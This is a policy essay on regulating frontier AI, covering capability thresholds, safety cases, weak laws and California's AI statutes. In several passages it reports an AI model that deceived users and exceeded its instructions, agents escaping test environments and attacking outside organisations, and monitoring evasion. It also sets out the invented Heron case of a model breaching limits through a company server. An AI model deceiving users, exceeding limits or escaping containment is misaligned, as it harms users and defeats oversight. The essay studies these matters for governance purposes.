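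OpenAI deserves some credit for slowing down when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, but a full halt would have stopped the smaller runs too. Whether a full halt was required depends on when Astra, or the unreleased July model, became Critical, and no outsider had the authority to decide that. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its rules at the time. It did judge Astra by the existing definition, so there is no sign that it changed this threshold to suit the model.

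It is also unclear how far the law could enforce the halt. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework, which contains the thresholds, as including practices that go beyond the law. If the halt is one of those practices, a regulator may have no power to enforce it.

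OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The standard version refuses advanced security work such as writing a demonstration exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities. In October, OpenAI gave subscribers on several paid ChatGPT plans a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at a tenth of Astra's price per token. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra keeps the protections built for Astra.

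So OpenAI has still been able to sell a model rated "Critical" once it is satisfied with the safeguards, but these have limits. In a set of attempts to trick models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. They would then face other filters and monitoring, so their chance of obtaining useful help should be lower.

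The safeguards also have drawbacks. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also accepts that its restrictions will block some legitimate work by organisations trying to repair their own systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

A law could require someone other than the developer to classify a model. The EU already lets the Commission place a model in its strictest class. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which might at least make their thresholds comparable, but all of its founders would be companies that sell models.

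### Judging the developer instead of the model

A regulator that doubts its ability to classify models can ask whether the developer is competent to control them. This usually means writing broad principles instead of detailed rules. Suppose a rule requires developers to test dangerous models on computers with no internet connection, while a principle requires them to contain such models reliably. If a developer's test computers have no internet connection of their own but can reach a company server that has one, the developer has followed the letter of the rule but violated the principle.

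*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between specific rules and principles. Specific rules make clear what developers must do and are cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which precautions work, but they leave developers less certain and cost more to enforce because someone has to judge each case.

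For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely overseeing how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They recommend gradually moving to rules as knowledge in the field grows. They say their advice assumes, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Under these assumptions, a poorly informed regulator would have to judge companies that have reasons to mislead it.

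Their answer is that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules in advance. That seems plausible, because it is easier to find the flaws in one containment plan than to foresee the flaws in every plan. But regulators lose this advantage if they can't understand the plan, so the argument depends on the advice that they build expertise.

A safety case gives the regulator something definite to assess, because it breaks a broad claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe", into narrower ones and gives evidence for each.

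*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer could make for a model's safety. It could argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even if it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the advice of other AI systems that have proved credible.

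Below a well-chosen capability threshold, a developer's safety case can rely on the model lacking the dangerous capability. Once the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to show that its controls or the model's good behaviour are enough, which is harder. For example, OpenAI could not argue that Astra was unable to break into well-defended systems, so it had to rely on restricted access, monitoring and better behaviour in tests.

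### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

Britain's offshore oil industry has worked under a law of this kind for over thirty years. On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, and the disaster killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing. Officials had inspected the platform weeks before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the inspections were too superficial to test how the operator managed safety.

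Regulations that followed in 1992 required the operator of each platform to send a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive, which had taken over offshore safety from the energy department. The operator had to identify what could cause a major accident, explain how it managed safety, and show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. Under that test, an operator must add a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator could not run the platform until the regulator accepted the case.

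Operators therefore had to persuade the regulator that their controls were adequate, whereas previously they could carry on unless an inspector found something wrong. No British platform has since had a disaster on that scale, though such disasters are too rare for this to prove much.

A safety case can also fail completely. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case should have revealed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe. Instead it was full of errors, and BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified.

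Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. Writing the safety case became a paper exercise to confirm what they already believed. An independent adviser was supposed to challenge the work but did not do so properly. He recommended shorter, clearer documents, written by the people responsible for the aircraft. The Nimrod safety case is a particularly serious instance of symbolic compliance, because the purpose of a safety case is to make people think about danger.

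### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring complications that are hard to foresee.

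Several details of OpenAI's guidelines address the weakness that Haddon-Cave found. 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* explains that someone outside the team that wrote the safety case would write a dissenting report, identifying flaws and independently estimating the risk. The training team would have to respond. A group of senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, training would pause automatically. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI would publish its findings after a serious incident.

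A dissenting report might have helped with the Nimrod, where too few people seriously looked for reasons why the aircraft was unsafe. But everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI and might lose out from a delay. The proposal as described doesn't give any regulator the power to refuse, and that power was central to the offshore reform. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, though he thought it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

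OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system. The company admits that these requirements slow its releases.

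A regulator that had to accept or reject such a safety case would need several kinds of specialist. Security engineers could test whether a model could escape, and AI researchers could judge whether the tests had brought out its full abilities. People with experience of other dangerous industries could tell whether staff would stop a run in the middle of the night. All these specialists would need access to the company's logs and models. METR warns that a standard pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to internal systems.

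### One model under three regimes

An invented model called Heron shows how the three kinds of regulation differ. Heron writes software. If it runs for a week, it can break into well-defended computers, though its developer doesn't know this. When a task is very hard, Heron sometimes exceeds the limits that its users set. Its test computers have no internet connection, but they can fetch software from a company server that has one. An alarm sounds if a model tries to escape, but nobody responds to it at weekends.

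Under a compliance-focused law, every large developer must publish a safety plan, test each model for two weeks, keep records and install security updates within seven days. An inspector finds that the company server is six weeks behind on its updates. The developer installs them, which removes one of the flaws that Heron could have used to escape. The inspection is cheap, and any competent inspector would have reached the same result. But the law doesn't require any particular test results, so the developer can release Heron however it performs.

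A law based on capability requires strong filters and constant monitoring for any model that can break into at least 10 of 20 well-defended test systems. The testers give Heron one day for each system and it breaks into seven, so it stays below the threshold. Three months after release, users let it run for a week at a time, and it can break into 12. The tests revealed only 58% of the ability that users later found. If regulators had expected a gap of that size, they could have set an early warning at about six systems, 58% of the threshold, and Heron would have triggered it.

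Under a law based on the developer's capability, before training continues, Heron's developer must persuade a regulator that it can contain the model. The developer states in its safety case that the test computers are isolated. A network specialist at the regulator asks for a demonstration and, within two days, gets out of the test computers through the company server. She also asks who answered the last five alarms and learns that nobody answered two of them until Monday. The regulator refuses to approve the safety case until the developer has closed the route and hired weekend staff. The review takes eight specialists three months.

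| | Compliance-focused | System's capability | Developer's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it catches | The late security update | Heron's hacking ability, with longer tests or an early warning | The route to the internet and the unanswered alarms |
| What it can miss | What the tests reveal | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out, and faults in containment | Anything the specialists don't know to ask about |
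| Main cost | Two weeks of testing and routine inspections | Expensive tests, and restrictions on legitimate security work | Three months' delay, scarce experts and less predictable decisions |

The regulator's success depended on one person, a network specialist. Without that specialist, it might have accepted a neat diagram of isolated computers, as the ministry accepted the Nimrod's safety case. It could also have accepted an argument that Heron was too weak to escape, based on the same one-day test that misled everyone under the capability law.

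None of the three laws is certain to catch Heron's habit of ignoring limits. The capability law is the least suited to it, because the habit is a tendency rather than a capability. In a real case, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users and exceeded its instructions, although the company had already released a Critical model that behaved better. A law based only on capability would have given no basis for treating the two models differently. A safety case could catch the problem if the developer had to show that the model behaved well enough, but the evidence would come from tests that the model might recognise as tests.

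### When to use each

Compliance-focused rules work best when people already know that a precaution helps and an inspector can easily see whether a developer has taken it. Security updates, tamper-proof records and prompt incident reports are good candidates. Such rules are a poor choice when the right precaution is unknown or depends heavily on the model.

Capability rules are better than compliance rules when a danger comes from a specific ability that testers can demonstrate and that most developers' models are far from having. They work fairly well for hacking, because a working exploit is hard to dispute. They work less well for loss of control, because a model that can deceive its testers may also be able to hide that ability.

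Judging the developer makes most sense for a few companies with unfamiliar, high-stakes systems, where a long review is feasible and a general rule would soon be out of date. It would be excessive for hundreds of small developers. Giving this power to a regulator that lacks the necessary experts is also dangerous, because its approval would reassure the public without adding a real check.

A law could use all three in sequence. Training compute would identify the models that need early tests. If a model reached an early warning level or its tests were inconclusive, its developer would have to submit a safety case, which an independent body could reject. Once the body accepted it, each important claim would become a specific duty. If Heron's developer claimed that staff answer every alarm within 15 minutes, an ordinary inspector could then check the alarm records. This sequence would also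 move regulation gradually from principles to rules, as Schuett and colleagues recommend.

This sequence is weakest at its start. A small model that becomes dangerous when run for a long time might never reach the compute threshold, and a model that hides its abilities might never need a safety case. Every large developer should therefore have a few basic duties whatever its tests show, such as isolating models during training and reporting escapes. The regulator would also need the power to review a model that had passed its tests if evidence from its use, such as Heron's 12 break-ins, showed that the tests were wrong.

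## Is a weak standard better than none?

A regulator that can reject a developer's safety case needs experts, legal powers and political support, and few governments have all three. The AI law a legislature can pass is often much weaker. It will probably make people slightly safer this year than no law would. But it could leave them in more danger over a decade if it delays a stricter law, overrides one that already exists, or protects careless companies from lawsuits.

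### What a modest law can build

Before a state can enforce a strict AI law, it needs an office to receive reports, officials who understand them, and legal definitions of terms such as "frontier model". A weak law can supply these. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. But the law defines a critical safety incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, and names the office that receives the report. Legislators who want a shorter deadline now have to change only a few words.

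A weak law can also produce information. Suppose it requires developers only to publish how often their models escape from test environments. One developer reports three escapes in a year and another reports 80. Neither has broken the law, but customers and insurers can ask the second developer to explain its figure, and legislators who later want to set a limit will know what is normal. The figures could mislead them, since a developer that watches its models closely will find more escapes than one that doesn't look. Zaelke and Higdon describe disclosure as a "third wave" of environmental regulation, after direct commands and market-based schemes. Disclosure can put pressure on a firm even when its conduct is legal.

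OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes starting with safeguards that most parties agree on, learning from experience, and strengthening the rules as AI becomes more capable. This is sensible if the rules are actually strengthened. A developer might be content if they never were, so the proposal depends on what would make governments revisit them.

### Predictability and equal treatment

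Obeying even a modest law may have some value of its own. Zaelke and Higdon call compliance, the rule of law and good governance "indivisible". They define good governance as openness, participation, accountability, predictability and transparency, and argue that these depend on the rule of law, under which independent institutions apply the same rules fairly to everyone, including the people in power. Without compliance, they say, the rule of law is "an empty shell". They also argue that compliance helps the economy, because firms invest less where they can't rely on the law. They cite studies for the World Bank in which predictable enforcement by courts was the most robust predictor of economic growth.

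If a law requires every large developer to report the theft of a model within 15 days, and all of them obey, each knows that its competitors carry the same burden. Officials who dislike one company can't easily punish it for a delay they overlook in another. These are benefits even if the reports never prevent a theft.

However, this argument shows only that widespread disobedience damages governance, not that widespread obedience makes it good. Zaelke and Higdon accept that a society can have all three of their "indivisible" elements and still be badly governed. Predictability and equal treatment are reasons to have law in general, but strict laws can provide them too, so they are no reason to prefer a weak law. A law that is weak because it is vague may not even be predictable. For example, OpenAI and its critics could not agree on what OpenAI's own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

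### How a weak law can do harm

People may stop protecting themselves because they think the law protects them. A hospital that used to test AI software before buying it might instead accept a supplier's statement that it complies with California's AI safety law. If that law requires very little, the hospital's patients are less safe than before.

Legislators can also lose interest after passing one AI law, because they may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can tell them to wait and see how it works. Campaigners have limited time, and working on a weak bill leaves them less of it for a strong one. They lose little time when no stronger bill is competing for votes, since a group that mostly campaigns for strict rules can endorse a weak bill in an afternoon.

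A law that binds companies to their own promises may encourage them to promise less. Because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate documents for their legal duties, the law can enforce fewer of their promises, but this doesn't prove that the law lowered either company's ambitions.

The 1965 American law on cigarette warnings shows how a weak standard can displace a stronger one. In 1964, after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that packs and advertisements must warn of death from cancer and other diseases. The law Congress passed the next year required packs to say only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and it barred other authorities from requiring a different health statement on the pack. It required no warning in advertisements and stopped the commission from requiring one until 1969. Tobacco companies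 complied easily. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a later version of the law blocked some lawsuits by smokers who argued that advertisements should have carried better warnings.

Congress's first attempt displaced a stronger rule, but Congress tightened the requirements within a few years. It strengthened the warning's wording in 1969 and banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from 1971.

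### How much delay is too much?

An invented example shows why the timing of later laws matters. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 2% a year with no law, 1.8% with a weak law and 0.5% with a strict one. Suppose also that if the legislature passes nothing now, it will pass the strict law in three years. The expected number of disasters over ten years is then 3 × 0.02 + 7 × 0.005, or 0.095.

| What happens | Strict law arrives after | Expected disasters in ten years |
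|---|---|---|
| No weak law | 3 years | 0.095 |
| Weak law, no effect on timing | 3 years | 0.089 |
| Weak law speeds up the strict one | 2 years | 0.076 |
| Weak law delays the strict one | 5 years | 0.115 |

The weak law's direct benefit is tiny compared with its possible effect on the date of the strict law. More generally, let *r* be the yearly risk with no law, *w* the risk with the weak law, *s* the risk with the strict law, and *T* the number of years until the strict law would otherwise arrive. The weak law does more harm than good if it delays the strict one by more than

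*T*(*r* − *w*) / (*w* − *s*)

In the example, the tolerable delay is 3 × 0.2 / 1.3 years, or about five and a half months. It grows with *T*. If no strict law was ever likely to pass, the weak law has nothing to delay and is better than none. Supporters and opponents of a weak bill may therefore agree about its contents and disagree only about what the legislature would do without it.

### Do weak rules grow stricter?

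People who expect weak laws to lead to strong ones sometimes appeal to the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which a person who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1983 the psychologist Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the experiments on this effect and found mixed results, some of them in the opposite direction. A stranger agreeing to a favour is also very different from a legislature passing a law.

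History is inconclusive too, because some weak laws became strict and others stayed weak. Even where a strict law followed a weak one, growing public concern may have produced both. People also remember the famous laws that became strict, so a list made from memory will probably exaggerate how often this happens. And rules can tighten too late to do much good. The whaling nations agreed to suspend commercial whaling in 1982, after several species had collapsed under generous quotas.

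The Montreal Protocol is the optimists' best example. In 1987 it required only a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying gases. Its members later replaced that cut with a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries from 2000 to 1996. They also added other chemicals to the list. Judging the treaty only by its original target would have missed most of what it came to require.

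The drafters had made the treaty easy to tighten. Members had to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the latest scientific, technical and economic information. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of members' consumption could lower the limits on gases already covered. The new limits bound every member, even those that had voted against them, without further ratification.

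Circumstances also helped. In 1987 and 1988 scientists gathered strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making the gases, and the industry began to develop substitutes to sell to the same customers. Treaty members restricted trade in the gases with non-members, so staying out brought little advantage. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

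Lawmakers writing AI rules can copy the ozone treaty's procedures more easily than they can reproduce its circumstances. Scientists could measure the ozone layer every year, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the risk that an AI system escapes control. Chemical companies could also replace a harmful gas with a safer one and keep their customers, whereas an AI developer that gives up a dangerous ability, such as expert hacking, may lose much of what makes its model useful to paying customers.

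### California from 2024 to 2026

California's AI laws look at first like a weak rule growing stricter, although the story starts with a strong bill.

| Date | Measure | Main content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | SB 1047 | Safety duties, outside audits and a way to shut models down | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | Developers publish and follow their own frameworks | In force since January 2026 |
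| September 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for AI auditors | Newsom signed both |
| November 2026 | State recommendations | State safety standards, mandatory oversight and emergency shutdowns | Need new legislation |

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced further work with experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (Governor of California, 2024). She and her colleagues on a state working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June, and SB 53 drew on it. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

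California's SB 813 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. For much of the summer of 2026, the bill included plans for a state commission on AI safety, and an analysis for the State Assembly included a definition of "advanced safety standard". On 24 August, six days before the final vote, legislators removed the commission and the provisions directing the state to develop safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the changes but still thought the bill was premature.

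According to the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". An auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state must also convene working groups on auditing standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law therefore creates part of the system that mandatory audits would need, but it does not require any developer to hire such an auditor or undergo an audit.

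Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom used an executive order to bring forward several deadlines and ask experts how to strengthen the state's AI laws. The order suggests that the new framework might be "a floor, not a ceiling", according to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which the state released on 18 November. The state would set baseline safety standards rather than leaving this to the companies. Independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

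According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would also license auditors, and might assign them to companies so that developers could no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs that hire them.

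The proposed shutdown power has limits. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Their order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

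SB 53 probably helped bring about these proposals. Several extend its clauses, and its incident reports gave the state a system to build on. There is also little sign that passing SB 53 made Californian politicians complacent. Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*.

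But the escapes of 2026 seem to have mattered more. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). The November proposals came instead from the emergency process that Newsom ordered after AI agents attacked outside organisations, and his office cited dozens of recent incidents to justify the proposals. Without those incidents, the yearly review might have produced something much milder. Newsom, who may run for president, also benefits from contrasting himself with a federal government that he accuses of leaving regulation to the companies.

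The recommendations also return to ideas that Newsom rejected when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. California took two years to come back to those ideas. It would be unfair to blame SB 53 for this, since the veto came before SB 53 existed, and the realistic alternative to that weaker law in 2025 was no law.

Nobody yet knows whether the recommendations will become law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Legislators could still remove the strictest parts, as they did with SB 813.

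### Delay in Europe and pressure from Washington

The European Union started with stricter rules for high-risk AI and then postponed them by 12 to 16 months. The postponement took effect days before the first of these rules was due to apply in August 2026.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) had explained in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* why those standards would be hard to write. The EU's specification for HIV tests states how many experiments to run and what results a test must achieve. By contrast, the AI Act requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", without saying what counts as effective. The Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of all eight as middling or poor.

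The delay lends some support to the case for weak laws. A modest law that is in force may do more good than a demanding one that keeps being postponed because nobody has built what it needs. But the EU did not postpone its rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Commission can already enforce them. The delay shows that strict rules need preparation, but it doesn't show that they can't work.

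In the United States, the main threat to state AI laws comes from the federal government. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. Government Technology reported in 2025 that President Trump's spending bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation. The House had approved a ten-year moratorium, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order discouraging state AI laws and seeking a uniform national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold funding from them.

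In February 2026 Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Whether that would make Americans safer depends on whether states could still add stricter rules. If Congress made SB 53 a national minimum, developers in every state would have to publish and follow a framework, and California could still add audits and shutdown orders. If Congress made the same requirements the only permitted standard, California could not adopt its November recommendations.

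### When compliance is a defence in court

A weak standard does more damage if a company can use it to defeat a lawsuit. American courts have long resisted letting companies use industry custom this way. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and a companion, lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard a storm warning by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers, which few tug owners supplied at the time. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the two tugs' owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. By the same reasoning, a developer that tests dangerous agents with poor isolation can't excuse itself merely by showing that its competitors do too.

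Courts usually treat safety statutes in a similar way. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the rule in 1998. A product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risk the statute was meant to reduce. The jury can consider compliance as evidence but may still find a compliant product defective. The law treats statutory standards mostly as minimums, so a company that meets them still has a reason to take an obvious extra precaution.

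There are exceptions, and in federal law on medical devices they can depend on how rigorous the official check was. In 1996 the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that regulators had cleared as equivalent to older devices, a review that took about 20 hours on average. In 2008 it blocked a suit over a catheter that had gone through the full review of safety and effectiveness, which took about 1,200 hours. Michigan went further with medicines. From 1996 it shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits over federally approved drugs, and it repealed that protection only in 2023.

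An early version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have let a private body certify an AI model and made the certificate a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. An analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that immunity removes a reason to take care and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its consumer attorneys both opposed the bill.

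The final law removed the immunity. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under the new standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, which is close to the usual American rule. Oddly, the wording mentions whether a company had an audit but not whether it passed. A company might cite a critical audit as evidence of its diligence, while the injured person would cite the same report as proof that the company knew about the fault. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear and expects that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

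European law gives compliance more weight by presuming that a company that follows a harmonised standard meets the AI Act's requirements. A regulator that disagrees has to show why. The presumption saves both sides effort if the standard is precise and demanding, but it also protects every company that follows a lenient one if industry representatives on the drafting committee have written it that way. Pouget and Zuhdi found that the European standards bodies were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority.

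The presumption covers only the duties that the standard addresses, and following a standard does not give a company general immunity from claims for compensation. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, a national authority that finds a high-risk system dangerous must require corrective action even if the system complies with the Act.

### When to accept a weak standard

A weak standard is most likely to help when nothing stronger is achievable and the law leaves room for a stronger one later. It should set a minimum that other authorities can exceed, and companies should get no immunity for meeting it. The less a standard requires, the less protection from lawsuits a company should get for following it, so a certificate that takes 20 hours to earn is a poor reason to reject a claim from someone injured by the company's product.

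The law also needs to require disclosure of facts that could show it is inadequate. If it only requires published safety plans, officials and voters may become more confident without anyone becoming safer. Requiring reports of escapes could produce evidence that the plans don't work, which would give officials and voters a reason to tighten the law before a disaster.

SB 53 does reasonably well by these tests. It gives developers no immunity and leaves other state laws in place, so the Attorney General can sue OpenAI under them. However, it stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Its narrow definition of an incident is a more serious weakness, because the state may never receive the reports that would show where the law falls short.

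Its yearly review is also weaker than the one in the Montreal Protocol, because the technology department can only recommend changes and the legislature must pass a new law to make each one. Legislators could instead let a regulator tighten certain requirements, such as reporting deadlines and the minimum security for test environments, within stated limits. They could also schedule stricter duties in advance, so that companies would have to persuade the legislature to stop the change. Europe's postponement shows that companies sometimes succeed, but they would at least have to make their case in public.

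## What would show that AI safety rules are working?

Accepting a weak law in the hope of improving it makes sense only if someone can later tell whether it worked. Governments find this hard even with much older rules. In 2012 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *Two papers on regulatory performance (OECD)* (2012), the paper discusses how complex it is to attribute changes in people's welfare to changes in regulation, and lists indicators for measuring outcomes. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) reports that the OECD still thought governments needed to do more to find out which of their procedures advanced their goals.

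### Activity, conduct and results

Coglianese, in *Building Better Compliance*, divides effective regulation into three steps. The government makes rules and enforces them, companies change their conduct, and the changed conduct improves conditions in the world. He calls compliance a bridge between the first step and the last. An evaluator should measure each step separately. For AI, the regulator's activity includes the information requests it sends and the fines it imposes. Developers' conduct includes how well they isolate their test computers. The results are changes in the number of escapes, break-ins and injuries.

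Activity is the easiest thing to count, so many evaluations measure only that. Coglianese calls this "bean counting". A regulator that brings no cases in a year might oversee an industry in which everyone obeys the rules or one in which nobody does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks have expanded, more organisations have adopted responsible-AI policies, and more countries have government safety institutes. These changes show effort, but not that AI systems are doing less harm.

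Results can also make a rule look more or less effective than it is. American air became much cleaner over fifty years, but Coglianese points out that some of the improvement came from factories moving abroad. With AI, the more likely mistake is giving a law too little credit. Suppose escapes from test environments rise from 50 to 80 a year after a law passes, but would have risen to 150 without it because models had become better at hacking. The law would have prevented 70 escapes a year, even though escapes rose by 60%.

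When a rule bans a harm directly, as a law against fraud does, full compliance means the harm doesn't occur. For example, if every developer complied with a law against letting their AI agents break into other people's computers, there would be no such break-ins. But most AI rules require plans, tests and reports, so an evaluator has to measure the harm separately.

### Finding a fair comparison

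To estimate what would have happened without a rule, researchers need a group or a period that the rule did not affect. Susan Dudley, who studies regulation at George Washington University, lists several ways to get one: randomised experiments, pilot schemes, different thresholds or start dates, and differences between jurisdictions.

Simply comparing 2025 with 2026 would not isolate the effect of California's SB 53, because the models changed a good deal between those years and several developers had written frameworks before the law required them. The state also has no earlier count of incident reports, because it began collecting them only when the law took effect.

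Researchers could instead compare developers that the law covers with those it doesn't. Let *A* be the rate of escapes at covered developers and *B* the rate at the others. The estimated benefit of the law is

(*A* before − *A* after) − (*B* before − *B* after)

If escapes per thousand test runs fell from 10 to 6 at covered developers and from 8 to 7 at the others, the law's estimated effect would be a reduction of 4 − 1, or 3 escapes per thousand runs. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is doubtful because SB 53 applies to the companies with the largest models, and those models' ability to escape is probably growing fastest. There are also only a few such companies, and one near the threshold could keep its models just small enough to stay outside the law.

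Comparing places where a rule starts at different times works well when each place has its own factories or drivers, but poorly for AI, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. When Illinois begins requiring audits in 2028, any improvement they bring will probably reach Californians too, so California will no longer be a useful comparison.

It would be better to stagger the dates by company. A regulator could randomly choose six of twelve developers to audit in January, compare them with the other six in June, and audit those six in July. With only twelve companies, the comparison would miss a small effect but might reveal a large one. Governments usually give every company the same date instead. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force set a single deadline of 31 December for frontier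 developers to hire outside safety auditors. A single early date may well be right if auditing is urgent, but it leaves no unaudited frontier developers for comparison.

### Why a clean record proves so little

People often treat the absence of a disaster as evidence that the rules are working. How much it can prove depends on how many developers ran for how many years. Let *p* be the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe in a year, and *n* the number of developer-years observed, so that ten developers running for one year count as ten. If the risks are independent and *p* stays constant, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on *p* by asking how high it could be before a clean record had only a 5% chance of happening:

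*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Developer-years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance per developer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row shows that one year without a catastrophe can't rule out a risk as high as 26%. It isn't an estimate of the actual risk. If ten developers each had a one-in-four chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of them did. To lower the bound to 0.1%, ten developers would have to operate for about 300 years without a catastrophe.

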